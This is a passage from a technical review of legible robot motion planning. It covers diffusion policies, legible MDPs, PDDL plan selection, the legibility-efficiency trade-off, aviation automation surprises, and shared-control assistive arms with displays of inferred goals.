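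With the label set to 1, this system matched *Legibility Diffuser* on distance from the wrong block, scoring 3.88 against 3.85 in the three-dimensional simulation, where the unguided model scored 3.05. As the label rose, the paths became steadily more legible by the system's own measure. The labels come from ranks, so the middle label, 0, marks only the median path in the training set. Shi and colleagues call this the most predictable motion, but it is close to the efficient path only if the sampled curves lean toward the other block about as much as away from it.

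In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) switch between legible and efficient motion based on the positions of the robot and the goals. They trained a Diffusion Policy on 200 demonstrations and froze it. They then trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth. Each network takes a compact description of where the goals are and outputs numbers that scale and shift the middle layer of the frozen model. The software draws an ellipse from the robot's current position to somewhat beyond the target. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, it uses the legible style, and otherwise the efficient one.

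Jacquet Crétides and colleagues compared this with their own reimplementation of *Legibility Diffuser*, on scales set by the range of the demonstrations:

| Block task | Distance from other block, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| *Legibility Diffuser* | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned model | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

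The style-conditioned model's motions are somewhat less clear in ambiguous scenes, but they take much less effort in both ambiguous and unambiguous scenes. The model also worked on a real robot arm without retraining. It took about five seconds to generate a motion, about as long as the unmodified model. That delay is acceptable before a reach begins, but too long when the robot is responding to a person's joystick input.

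All three groups leave tests with human observers to future work, so their results don't show that anyone understood these motions sooner. They show only that the arm keeps away from the wrong object, which made motion more legible in the earlier experiments with two neighboring objects.

### Choosing actions one at a time

Many robot decisions concern what to do next rather than the shape of a path, such as what to fetch first when setting a table or which corridor to take. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, chosen to earn the highest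 expected total reward.

Legibility does not fit this model easily, because an observer's current belief depends on everything the robot has done so far. With four actions per step, there are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. The planner can treat the observer's belief as part of the state, but it then has to plan for each of the many beliefs the observer may hold when the robot reaches a given place.

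*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes two methods that model an observer's belief about the goal. MacNally and colleagues (2018) used a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden, to predict how different ways of choosing actions would change that belief. They called this transparent planning. Miura and Zilberstein (2020) built the observer's belief into what they called a legible MDP, which also covers actions with uncertain outcomes. They found that a planner can raise legibility almost without limit if it accepts a high enough cost, so it nearly always has to balance legibility against cost.

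The problem becomes an ordinary MDP again if the robot earns a reward for what each action would reveal on its own. In the joystick example, an arm meant to signal the tissue would earn the most for moving left, away from the cup. Liu and colleagues likewise score single actions in shared control, where the user can redirect the arm at any moment. But this kind of reward ignores what the observer already knows, so the robot may keep making inefficient, obvious moves long after she has understood.

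Faria and colleagues (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, developed PoL-MDP, a framework that handles uncertain outcomes and needs less computation than earlier methods. Its policies are designed both to accomplish the task and to be legible. They also used these policies as demonstrations for a second agent, which had to infer the reward by inverse reinforcement learning. The agent learned better from them than from the optimal policies normally used for such demonstrations, so the departures from optimal behavior were informative, at least for a software observer. The researchers also asked people to infer a mobile robot's goal from its actions.

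Persiani and Hellström use an existing planner instead of building a special one. They describe the robot's actions in PDDL, a standard language that specifies the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The planner produces k different plans for the true goal. For each plan, the software calculates what an observer would believe after each step, averages the results, and subtracts a penalty γ for the plan's length. It then picks the plan with the best score.

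The observer in this method compares two plans for every possible goal: the cheapest plan overall, and the cheapest one that contains the actions seen so far. Dividing the first cost by the second gives a number R, and the observer considers the actions more likely for goals with a higher R:

P(actions | goal) ∝ exp(R/τ)

Here τ sets how sensitive the observer is to waste. Because R is a ratio, the same detour lowers it less in a longer plan. A two-step detour lowers R to 0.83 when the best plan has 10 steps, but only to 0.98 when it has 100. The observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's model would treat both detours alike. Calculating R also takes a lot of computation. With 200 plans of 17 steps and four possible goals, the software has to solve about 13,600 planning problems.

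The robot and the observer may also have different information. Persiani and Hellström give the example of a scout robot in a damaged building whose commander follows it on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot calculates legibility using her map and cost using its own. Some rough ground is missing from her map. Going around it would look to her like heading for a different room, so the robot's most legible route crosses it.

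On nine standard planning problems, with k = 200 and no penalty for length, the chosen plans scored on average 1.54 times as high on legibility as the shortest plans and were 2.09 times as long. A small penalty (γ = 0.01) reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one (γ = 0.1) removed nearly all the difference. Results varied widely between problems. When the observer saw every action, plans for moving around a campus became 1.32 times as legible with 10 percent more steps, but plans for stacking blocks became six times as long, because the robot could repeat loops of actions that pointed to its goal. In a network-intrusion problem, legibility did not improve. Raising k from 50 to 200 continued to produce more legible plans, so the best of 200 is probably not the most legible plan possible.

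### Replanning among moving people

In a restaurant, both the people a robot might be approaching and the obstacles in its way keep moving, so a finished trajectory soon goes out of date. Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, added legibility to a local planner, which plans only a short stretch ahead and keeps replanning. In each cycle, it first plans an ordinary path toward every person the robot might be approaching, as a prediction of what an observer would expect. It then plans the path that the robot will follow, with the lowest value of

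C_task + λ_sim · C_sim + λ_fov · C_fov

The first term covers distance to the goal, obstacles, smoothness and speed. The second compares the robot's direction of motion at each moment with the predicted paths, penalizing similarity to paths toward the wrong people and rewarding similarity to the path toward the right one. This comparison leaves out any part of the path that the target person cannot see, and counts for more when the robot is still far from the target relative to the other people. The third term keeps the robot in the target person's field of view. The planner needs neither V_G nor a belief calculation, so it is fast enough to run on board.

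Amirian and colleagues showed 132 people videos of a simulated Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, approaching one of two people. Participants watched the first three quarters of the route in three clips and said after each whom the robot was approaching. They did significantly better with *Legibot* than with the ordinary planner in the first two clips, but not in the third, by which time the destination was fairly obvious. On a score that gave early answers more weight, the confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for *Legibot* and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary planner. Amirian and colleagues had hoped for at least 0.8 and concluded that the motion was legible, but not highly so. They also ran the planner on a real Pepper in their laboratory, after adding a depth camera, a laser scanner and a faster computer.

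They report that the similarity term can make the robot zigzag to avoid resembling the wrong paths. The formula also suggests a weakness in scenes with several other people. With one other person, the similarity term favors moving sideways, as in the gradient method. But the term adds up the penalties for all the wrong people and subtracts only one reward, so with three other diners ahead, it would favor driving backward, and only the task cost would keep the robot moving toward its table. The study had only one other person in each scene.

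The methods differ mainly in where they get their model of the observer and in how much they have to compute:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | C, the possible goals, and V_G for each | Small enough steps raise the modeled score | Obstacles, several peaks, a wrong C |
| Reinforcement learning from responses | People who take part in many trials | Nothing formal, but the reward reflects real reactions | New layouts |
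| Learned observer or legibility function | Labeled trajectories or demonstrations | Nothing beyond a fit to the data | Scenes and people unlike those in the data |
| Diffusion models | Varied demonstrations and an opposing goal or labels | Nothing formal; motion tends to stay close to the demonstrations | No legible examples in the data; guidance that is too strong |
| Legible MDPs | A model of the task and of the observer | The best policy for that observer, if the planner can solve the problem exactly | Too many possible beliefs to plan for |
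| Choosing among ready-made plans | A PDDL description and the observer's version of it | Every plan reaches the goal | Loops; the best plan may not be among the k |
| *Legibot* | Positions of people and obstacles, and two hand-set weights | Nothing for the route as a whole | Zigzags, and probably several people ahead |

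## What legibility costs in efficiency

A legible path is usually longer than an efficient one, and the extra length soon stops being worthwhile. In the two-cup example, suppose the hand can also move to (2, 1), well to the right of the target, before coming back to it. The cost function is again path length, with k = 5.

| | Straight, through (0.25, 1) | Through (1, 1) | Through (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
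| Belief in the right cup at that waypoint | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| Extra length of the whole path | 0% | 7% | 31% |
| Legibility score | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Belief after 1.41 units of travel | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The detour through (1, 1) adds 0.29 to the path length and 0.27 to the observer's belief at the first waypoint. A wider swing through (2, 1) adds another 0.98 to the length but only 0.04 to the belief, about a twentieth of the earlier gain per unit of distance. Even this comparison is biased toward the wide swing, because the hand takes longer to reach (2, 1). The last row compares the paths after equal travel, where the belief is only 0.02 higher for the wide swing.

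### A weight or a limit

A designer can control this trade-off in two ways. One is to choose the action or path with the highest value of

w · legibility + task performance

where w is the legibility weight. At w = 0 the robot ignores the observer. Liu and colleagues use this form for single actions in shared control. Their legibility term is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the action would be for a user with the inferred goal, divided by how likely it would be for the most easily confused alternative. Task performance is minus the distance that remains after the action. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, combine the two terms in a similar way for a robot that meets people in a hallway and replans 20 times a second.

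If task performance in the two-cup example is measured as minus the path length, the straight reach scores highest when the weight w is below about 2.5. The path through (1, 1) scores highest between about 2.5 and 25, and the wide swing scores highest above that. These values depend on the unit of length, so a weight that suits one robot may not suit another. Liu and colleagues used weights of 5 and 10 on a screen measured in pixels, and 1 on a real arm.

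Their screen experiment also showed diminishing returns from raising w. Increasing it from 0 to 5 raised the share of trials in which people identified the inferred goal from 54 to 96 percent, but increasing it to 10 added only 3 percentage points. Ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.25 out of 10 to 7.00, then were about the same at the highest weight, at 6.95. Some participants found the robot too assertive at that weight.

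The other way is to maximize legibility while keeping the efficiency cost C at or below the predictability bound B. In the example, this gives the path through (1, 1) for any B from 4.41 up to just under 5.40.

### How the planner stays within the bound

Dragan and Srinivasa built the bound into their gradient method. While the path costs less than B, the planner takes the ordinary step toward higher legibility. Once a step would exceed the bound, the update becomes

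ξ_new = ξ_old + (1/η) · M⁻¹ · (∇Legibility − λ · ∇C)

with

λ = [∇Cᵀ · M⁻¹ · ∇Legibility + η · (C − B)] / [∇Cᵀ · M⁻¹ · ∇C]

As before, η sets the step size and M spreads each change smoothly along the path. The first part of λ removes whatever portion of the step would raise C, so the path changes shape at roughly constant C. Because the planner treats C as linear near the current path, which is only approximately true, C can drift above B. When it does, the second part changes the path to bring C back down.

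When the path stops changing, ∇Legibility equals λ · ∇C. This is also the condition for a maximum of Legibility − λC, which is the weighted form with w = 1/λ. λ is therefore the rate at which legibility would increase if the designer allowed slightly more cost. The designer can fix the cost with a bound, in which case λ depends on the scene, or fix λ with a weight, in which case the cost does.

With two goals and squared speeds as the cost, more bending always raises the legibility score a little, so a planner with a bound bends the path as far as the bound allows, even when the goal is already obvious. A weighted planner stops when the added cost outweighs the weighted gain in legibility. Because the score cannot exceed 1, the weighted planner's extra cost is at most w times the gap between the efficient path's score and 1. In the two-cup example with w = 10, that limit is 2.6 units of length.

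The weighted form can miss some worthwhile compromises, a drawback that *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes for robot planning in general. Suppose a fourth path to the right cup has length 5.00 and a legibility score of 0.87. With B = 5.00, the planner would choose it because it is the most legible path allowed. No weight would select it, because either the path through (1, 1) or the wide swing always has a higher total. Wilde and colleagues instead minimize the largest of the weighted costs, which found a wider range of compromises in simulations.

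When a planner combines several costs, one of them may make the bound unnecessary. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) leaves out Dragan and Srinivasa's λC because its cost already includes a term that discourages very long trajectories.

### Why a higher score can mean a stranger path

Without a limit, the legibility score keeps rising as the path gets stranger, because the observer model always assumes the robot is reaching for one of the objects on the table. If the hand first went to (10, 1), the whole path would be nearly five times as long as the straight one. This would be a very inefficient way to reach either cup, but even more so for the left one, so the model would assign a 99.99 percent probability to the right cup.

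A real person might conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan calls this the "something else" hypothesis in her thesis and treats the bound as an approximate way to keep its probability low. Suppose the observer in the two-cup example initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 2 percent, and that under it she considers every motion a tenth as likely as an efficient reach is when the robot wants a cup. Her belief in the right cup at the three waypoints is then 0.69, 0.94 and 0.29. On the wide swing, she is about 70 percent sure that the robot wants neither cup. The exact values depend on these invented numbers, but the reversal has a general cause. A longer detour makes the motion less likely for both cups, while all motions are equally likely under "something else".

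Other optimizers have the same problem. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer that tries random variations of a path, and the paths became increasingly extreme as the number of iterations rose from 80 to 1,000. Their objective doesn't bound C, so how strange the motion becomes depends partly on how long the optimizer runs.

### Testing the bound on people

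Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to rise with B at first and then fall. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 usable responses. Each person watched one 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals, and stopped it when confident which goal the dot was heading for. The seven trajectories were the efficient one and the most legible ones for B values of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Scoring was the same as in the experiment with three characters, so early correct answers scored highest.

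The bound significantly affected scores (p < .001) and accounted for about 20 percent of their variation (η² = .2), ten times as much as the difference between the two hand-designed reaches in the earlier experiment. Every trajectory with a bound of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the efficient one. The average score was highest at B = 40 and did not fall significantly at higher bounds, even at 320. The data ruled out a drop of more than 2.81 points between 40 and 320 (p = .05), on a scale where the seven trajectories averaged between 15 and 27.

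This result supports only half of the prediction. Going beyond 40 brought little benefit, but the result does not show that it confused anyone. This may be because, at the largest bound, people tended either to answer almost immediately or to wait until the end, so the score revealed little about what they thought in the middle of the motion.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people. Each person watched the first half of one of three trajectories: the efficient one, the one for B = 40, or the one for B = 320. Participants guessed the robot's goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against it, was highest for B = 40. The belief that the robot was heading for neither goal was much stronger among people who saw the trajectory for B = 320 than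 among those who saw the one for B = 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001).

The drop in confidence from 40 to 320 is less certain. The 2013 paper reports it as significant but gives t(57) = 2.43 with p = 0.45, and Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 article and Dragan's thesis repeat the number. Those values are incompatible, since this t corresponds to a p of about 0.02 uncorrected, or about 0.045 with the Tukey correction for multiple comparisons that the main experiment used. The printed p is most likely missing a zero, in which case the result would be only just significant. The belief in "neither goal" is stronger evidence that an overly exaggerated path confuses people.

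Both studies used a dot, one scene and two goals. The value 40 is in the units of that scene's cost, so it can't be applied directly to a robot arm on a kitchen table. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the bound B from each user, or setting it according to how ambiguous the efficient path is. They also suggest a smaller B for human characters, because viewers are less tolerant of odd movement in humans. The right bound may also change as an observer gets used to a robot.

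### The robot's time and the team's time

A longer path slows the robot, but it may save the person more time than the robot loses. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) describes the same trade-off between people. A volleyball player may exaggerate a pass so that a teammate can tell sooner where the ball is going. In their theory, people accept a worse movement when it helps the joint task enough. The sacrifice is how far the movement departs from the usual one, and the benefit is a better chance that the partner recognizes it in time.

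The robot that learned to press buttons with a partner made the same trade, because its reward depended on the team's speed. If robot and person can work in parallel, the team's time is

team time = max(R, I + H)

where R is how long the robot's motion takes, I is how long the person needs to infer its goal, and H is how long her own part takes. Compared with an efficient path, a legible one raises R and lowers I. The team finishes sooner if the robot, on its longer path, is done before the person would have been done after watching the efficient one:

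R_legible < I_efficient + H

Suppose the hand in the two-cup example moves one unit per second, and the person starts once her belief in the right cup reaches 0.9. That happens after 2.06 seconds on the straight path, 1.08 on the path through (1, 1) and 0.94 on the wide swing. The team's times in seconds are then:

| Person's part takes | Straight | Through (1, 1) | Through (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
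| 2 seconds | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 seconds | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 6 seconds | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The path through (1, 1) beats the straight one when the person's part takes more than about 2.35 seconds. The wide swing becomes the fastest only when her part takes more than about 4.3 seconds, and then by 0.14 seconds. This calculation uses the observer model without "something else". If the wide swing made her hesitate, it would lose that advantage.

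The formula also applies only if she can start once she knows the goal. If she has to wait until the robot hands her the cup, the detour delays them both. In shared control, the benefit is mainly that the user steers less, and legible assistance made the task take 12 percent longer on Liu and colleagues' real robot arm. Studies of team performance may also understate the time the robot loses. In Dragan's experiment on making tea with a robot, all the motions had the same duration, so the longer legible paths took the robot no extra time.

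### When to take the efficient path

There is no reason to give up efficiency for legibility if the efficient path already makes the goal clear, as it does when the other cup is behind the hand. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a possible destination at each end. A pedestrian there may still need to know on which side the robot will pass, and a detour can help show that. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a method by Bastarache and colleagues that gives legibility more weight in ambiguous situations and efficiency more weight elsewhere.

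Exaggerated motion also has no benefit when the person already knows the goal. In Dragan's tea experiment, the robot fetched two cups from the front and then two from the back. Once it had taken one cup of a pair, the participant knew which cup was next, so an exaggerated reach could give her no new information. A planner will reliably avoid this exaggeration only if its observer model includes what she knows. If the model gives the other goals zero probability, the legibility gradient is zero and the path stays straight, but a planner that still starts from equal probabilities will bend the path unnecessarily. People seem to make this adjustment themselves. Pezzulo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew the joint goal stopped signaling it as their partner's uncertainty fell.

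Any detour is wasted if nobody is watching (k = 0 in the model). Inattention is a matter of degree, which Goyal and colleagues measure as the inverse of k, and in their second study legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk more smoothly. A detour is also useless if it takes the robot out of the observer's field of view. In one simulation by Yammanuru and colleagues, the path most legible to someone who could see everything scored 0.33 for an observer with a limited view, while the straight path scored 0.44. A path planned for what that observer could see scored 0.45, so even the best detour barely improved on going straight.

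Shi and colleagues suggest that robots may need to put efficiency before legibility in time-critical tasks, which is one reason they made legibility adjustable. A robot with several things to fetch may be able to avoid some detours by choosing a better order. Dragan notes that the legibility score can also help a robot find the most legible order, for instance by leaving an easily confused object until its neighbor is gone.

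## Showing the person which goal the robot has inferred

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The term comes from aviation. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) collected questions pilots asked about such incidents, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews usually realized they had misunderstood the autopilot when the aircraft behaved oddly, for example by flying straight through the altitude where it should have leveled off, and seldom from the cockpit displays. By then they might have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users understand it only partly, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and all three conditions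 apply to the arm that moves toward either a tissue or a cup.

Many surprises come from mode confusion. A mode is a setting that changes what a control does. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites a description of mode confusion in which the crew believe the flight guidance system is in a different mode than it actually is, and so respond to it wrongly. The user of a robot that infers goals can be wrong in the same way about what the robot is trying to do.

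*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes how mode confusion contributed to a 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also switched the autopilot to a descent mode that left the engines at idle and ignored its programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact. As in the block-building game, the same action had a different effect because of a state the person was not aware of.

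Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Thirteen did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and only four managed the automation entirely correctly. Several pilots entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. They had expected it to understand what they wanted, as a human colleague would. An assistive arm does try to infer what its user wants, but the user then also has to keep track of which goal it has inferred, which is hidden from them.

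### Modes and control in assistive devices

The wheelchair-mounted JACO arm has seven movements to control, including opening and closing its gripper, but its joystick has only three directions. The user therefore switches between modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers, and a pattern of four small lights shows which mode is active. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used the arm every day. They said that remembering the mode took a lot of concentration. In a test with six nondisabled people and a similar arm, changing modes took 17.4 percent of the working time, and half an hour of practice did not make the changes noticeably faster.

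Herlant and colleagues then let the software switch modes, using a simulated robot that moved either horizontally or vertically. They did not tell the 13 participants when it would switch, and the first switch surprised many of them. All but two soon strongly preferred automatic switching, although it saved no measurable time. The software switched at fixed places on the map, so people could learn when to expect a change. An inferred goal is harder to anticipate because it depends on all the user's joystick inputs so far.

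Even a robot that has the right goal can leave its user feeling less in control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm to a can while software that already had the goal mixed in its own command to move straight there. As the software's share of control rose from 0 to 1, the hand took shorter paths, but people felt less that they were causing the movement. Stronger feelings of control were correlated with longer paths (r = 0.52). This does not show that one caused the other, because the software's share of control affected both. The 120 data points were also not independent, since each person contributed five.

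Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual motion as a real-time sign that she may be losing this feeling. By that measure, a legible detour could weaken it, since the detour may take the arm further from the direction she is pushing. The participants did not need assistive arms, but Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Full autonomy took them much less effort, but on average they were more satisfied with manual control.

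### Choosing a motion that shows the inferred goal

Liu and colleagues' method, legible shared autonomy, tries to let the user see which goal the robot has inferred before she gives up control. At each time step, the software first updates its belief b from her latest push, using Bayes' rule and the noisily rational formula from the joystick example. Here the cost of a push for goal G is its effort minus its progress, where progress is how much closer to G the push would bring the arm. The goal with the highest belief becomes the inferred goal, G*.

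The software then scores each possible action for the robot with the legibility term L, the log-ratio that compares G* with its closest rival:

L(action) = log P(action | G*) − log P(action | closest rival)

If L is zero, the action fits both goals equally well. A positive L favors G*, and a negative one favors the rival. The effort term is the same for both goals and cancels. With only two goals, this leaves

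L(action) = k · [progress toward G* − progress toward the rival] + a constant

The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The robot samples directions in a cone around the direct line to G*, all at full speed, and picks the one with the highest value of w · L minus the distance that would remain. It repeats this 30 times a second.

For short steps, and ignoring the limits of the cone, the best direction has a simple form:

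(1 + wk) · (direction to G*) − wk · (direction to the rival)

This is the same combination that *Legibility Diffuser* uses to contrast one goal with another, with wk in place of the guidance weight. It also explains why a small weight can have a large effect. In the screen experiment, the two targets were 36 pixels apart and at least 550 pixels from the start, so their directions differed by 2 degrees. If k were 1 per pixel, the robot's first moves toward the two targets would differ by 2 degrees at w = 0, 22 at w = 5 and 41 at w = 10.

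If one object is directly behind the other, the two directions are the same and the formula gives only the direct path. The arm's direction then cannot show which object the robot has inferred to be the goal.

### How the robot and the user share control

The arm does not simply carry out the robot's chosen action. While the user is pushing the stick, the software mixes the two:

motion = h · (her push) + (1 − h) · (robot's action)

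Her share h starts at 0.6 and can fall to 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the inferred goal. With the settings from the screen experiment,

h = 0.6 − 0.4 · c · n

where c = (b − 0.6)/0.4 measures confidence and n = (800 − d)/700 measures nearness. The software limits both to values between 0 and 1. Here b is the belief in the inferred goal and d is the distance to it in pixels. Near the goal, n is 1. At a belief of 0.5, c is 0 and her share stays at 0.6. At 0.9, c is 0.75 and her share is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

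| Belief in the inferred goal | User's share, 550 pixels away | User's share, 275 pixels away | User's share, 100 pixels away or closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues write that the user keeps full control below the confidence threshold of 0.6, but with these settings the robot supplies 40 percent of the motion even when it considers both targets equally likely.

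They also intend the changing share to show how confident the robot is. A user might feel the arm follow her less as the robot becomes surer. Collier and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of grasps with different levels of assistance. Most could tell the grasps apart when the robot's share differed by 0.2 or more, but not when it differed by 0.1. By that standard, a user near the target might notice the belief rising from 0.5 to 0.9, but probably not from 0.5 to 0.7.

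The rule gives the robot most control near the goal, where Liu and colleagues consider legible motion most informative. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score instead gives the most weight to the beginning of the motion. The beginning matters more for a user who wants to know whether she can stop steering, but she still supplies about half the motion then.

When the user lets go of the stick in Liu and colleagues' system, the robot takes over completely, whatever its belief. Even with a belief of only 0.51, the arm would continue to its inferred goal at full speed, and its belief would hardly change along the way because she would not be pushing toward either target. Letting the robot take over is convenient if she recognizes that it has inferred the right goal and wants the arm to finish. But she may also let go because she is confused or wants the arm to stop, which is what letting go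 does in Collier and colleagues' system.

### What the two experiments found

In the screen experiment, legible assistance helped people identify the inferred goal. People also thought the robot had understood them in 96 percent of trials at w = 5 and 99 percent at w = 10, up from 38 percent. They pushed the stick 47 percent less.

Part of this improvement may have come from better inference. With the targets 2 degrees apart, a user pushes the stick in almost the same direction for either one, so the input barely helps the software distinguish them. Legible motion shows the inferred target early, which gives the user a chance to correct it. The robot may therefore have been right more often by the halfway pause, in which case users who simply named their own target when asked about the robot's inferred goal would also have been correct more often. Liu and colleagues do not report separate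 results for trials in which the robot was right and those in which it was wrong.

In their second experiment, 15 people used a game controller to steer a real robot arm toward one of two small boxes 8 centimeters apart. Each person did five trials with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance (w = 1):

| Average | Ordinary assistance | Legible assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 5.08 | 8.25 |
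| Collaboration, out of 10 | 5.28 | 8.17 |
| Control effort | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Time per trial | 9.9 s | 11.1 s |

Control effort, measured as the average strength of the push at each moment, fell by 27 percent. The legible trials lasted longer, so total pushing fell by less, roughly 18 percent. The reduction varied a great deal from person to person.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people recognized when the robot had inferred the right goal and handed over control sooner. The screen experiment makes this plausible, but the arm study did not test it. The experimenters never asked people which goal the robot had inferred, because stopping the arm midway would have interrupted the interaction and raised safety risks. People may have pushed less for another reason, for instance because an arm that moved decisively to one side seemed to need less help.

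Liu and colleagues call perceived understanding the "primary driver" of the collaborative experience, but the close correlation between the two ratings in the arm study (r = 0.93) does not show this. The same person gave both ratings right after the same trial, so someone who liked a motion for any reason would probably have rated it highly on both. The screen experiment gives another reason to doubt the claim, because when the weight rose from 5 to 10, average intuitiveness increased from 6.70 to 8.35 but collaboration stayed at about 7.

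### When the robot is confidently wrong

Neither experiment deliberately tested a robot that was confident of the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that legible, assertive assistance could make such a mistake harder for the user to ignore. Under the sharing rule, if the arm is near the wrong object, the robot's belief in that object is 0.9, and the user pushes the stick directly away from it at full strength, she contributes 0.3 of full speed and the robot contributes 0.7 in the opposite direction. The arm therefore keeps approaching the wrong object at 40 percent of full speed, and it goes even faster if she releases the stick. She can outweigh the robot only once its belief has dropped below 0.7.

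Her pushes count as evidence, but pulling back may not help much. If the object she wants is right beside the wrong one, pulling back moves the arm away from both and barely changes the robot's belief. She would need to push sideways, toward the object she wants, and she may not think of that when the arm is about to knock something over. Legible motion gives her earlier warning, while her share of control is still larger. A trial with deliberately wrong inferences could show whether that warning makes up for the robot's greater control later.

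The benefit of legible motion is also easiest to show with two neighboring targets, but most tables have more objects. L accounts for only the closest competing target at each step, and no detour can distinguish a target that sits between two others, as in the three-cup example.

### What a display should show

A display can show the inferred goal directly, even when the arm's motion is ambiguous. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested visual and audible feedback with 25 people in two assistive tasks. Feedback about the inferred goal more reliably aligned the robot's inference with the user's intention and reduced the number of corrections. Participants preferred seeing the information to hearing it. Showing the probability the robot assigned to every goal did not consistently improve alignment or trust.

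Showing only the goal may not be enough, however. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir had 27 people pick up objects with a robot arm while wearing an augmented reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room. One group saw no images of the robot's plans, another saw a sphere around the object the software had inferred was the goal, and a third saw the sphere and a series of virtual robot hands along the arm's intended path. Only the third group went without using the control stick for a significantly larger part of the motion than the group without images. The images made the robot seem more predictable but did not significantly improve ratings of its usability.

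With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit of the sphere alone. Showing the path is still useful because an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before it can grasp it, for example when a joint has reached its limit. A user who sees only the sphere may take this for a mistake and intervene. In the terms used for robot motion, the sphere makes the robot's goal legible, and the ghostly hands make its movement predictable. Liu and colleagues' detours may reveal the goal, but they do not show how the arm will get there.

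The same need arises with robotic wheelchairs, even those that do not infer a goal. A chair that avoids obstacles may turn when its user steers straight ahead. Zolotas and Demiris (2019) say in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* that such unexpected responses often bewilder or frustrate people, and propose that a chair explain its assistance as it gives it. In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris describe an earlier system that used a headset to show how the chair's controller was working and where the chair was likely to go next. According to Brooks and Szafir, such explanations improved people's driving.

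### The cost of watching

A display helps only if the user notices it, and a user who has to keep checking it cannot do much else. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* by giving ten people a second task. While teaching a robot arm where to put a cup, for instance, they also played a game in which they followed a moving target with a mouse. The game's screen was at a right angle to the robot, so nobody could watch both at once.

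Participants tried four kinds of feedback. A panel on the game's screen showed the robot's belief and printed an alert when the robot needed help. A headset drew the paths to the likely goals and faded those the robot had ruled out. A wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed help. The fourth kind combined the headset with the wristband.

The robot sends an alert when its uncertainty is about to matter. For each possible goal, it calculates how much worse its planned step would be than the best step for that goal, and it weights these losses by its belief:

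loss = Σ b(G) · [value of the best step for G − value of the planned step for G]

The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds a threshold. Mullen and colleagues use minus the squared distance to the goal as the value. Suppose two shelves are equally likely goals, one 20 centimeters above the hand and the other 20 centimeters below, and the robot plans to move 1 centimeter straight ahead. When the shelves are 100 centimeters ahead, the loss is about 4. At 10 centimeters it is about 25, because the robot now has to go up or down. The wristband then vibrates at the top and bottom to suggest that the user push up or down.

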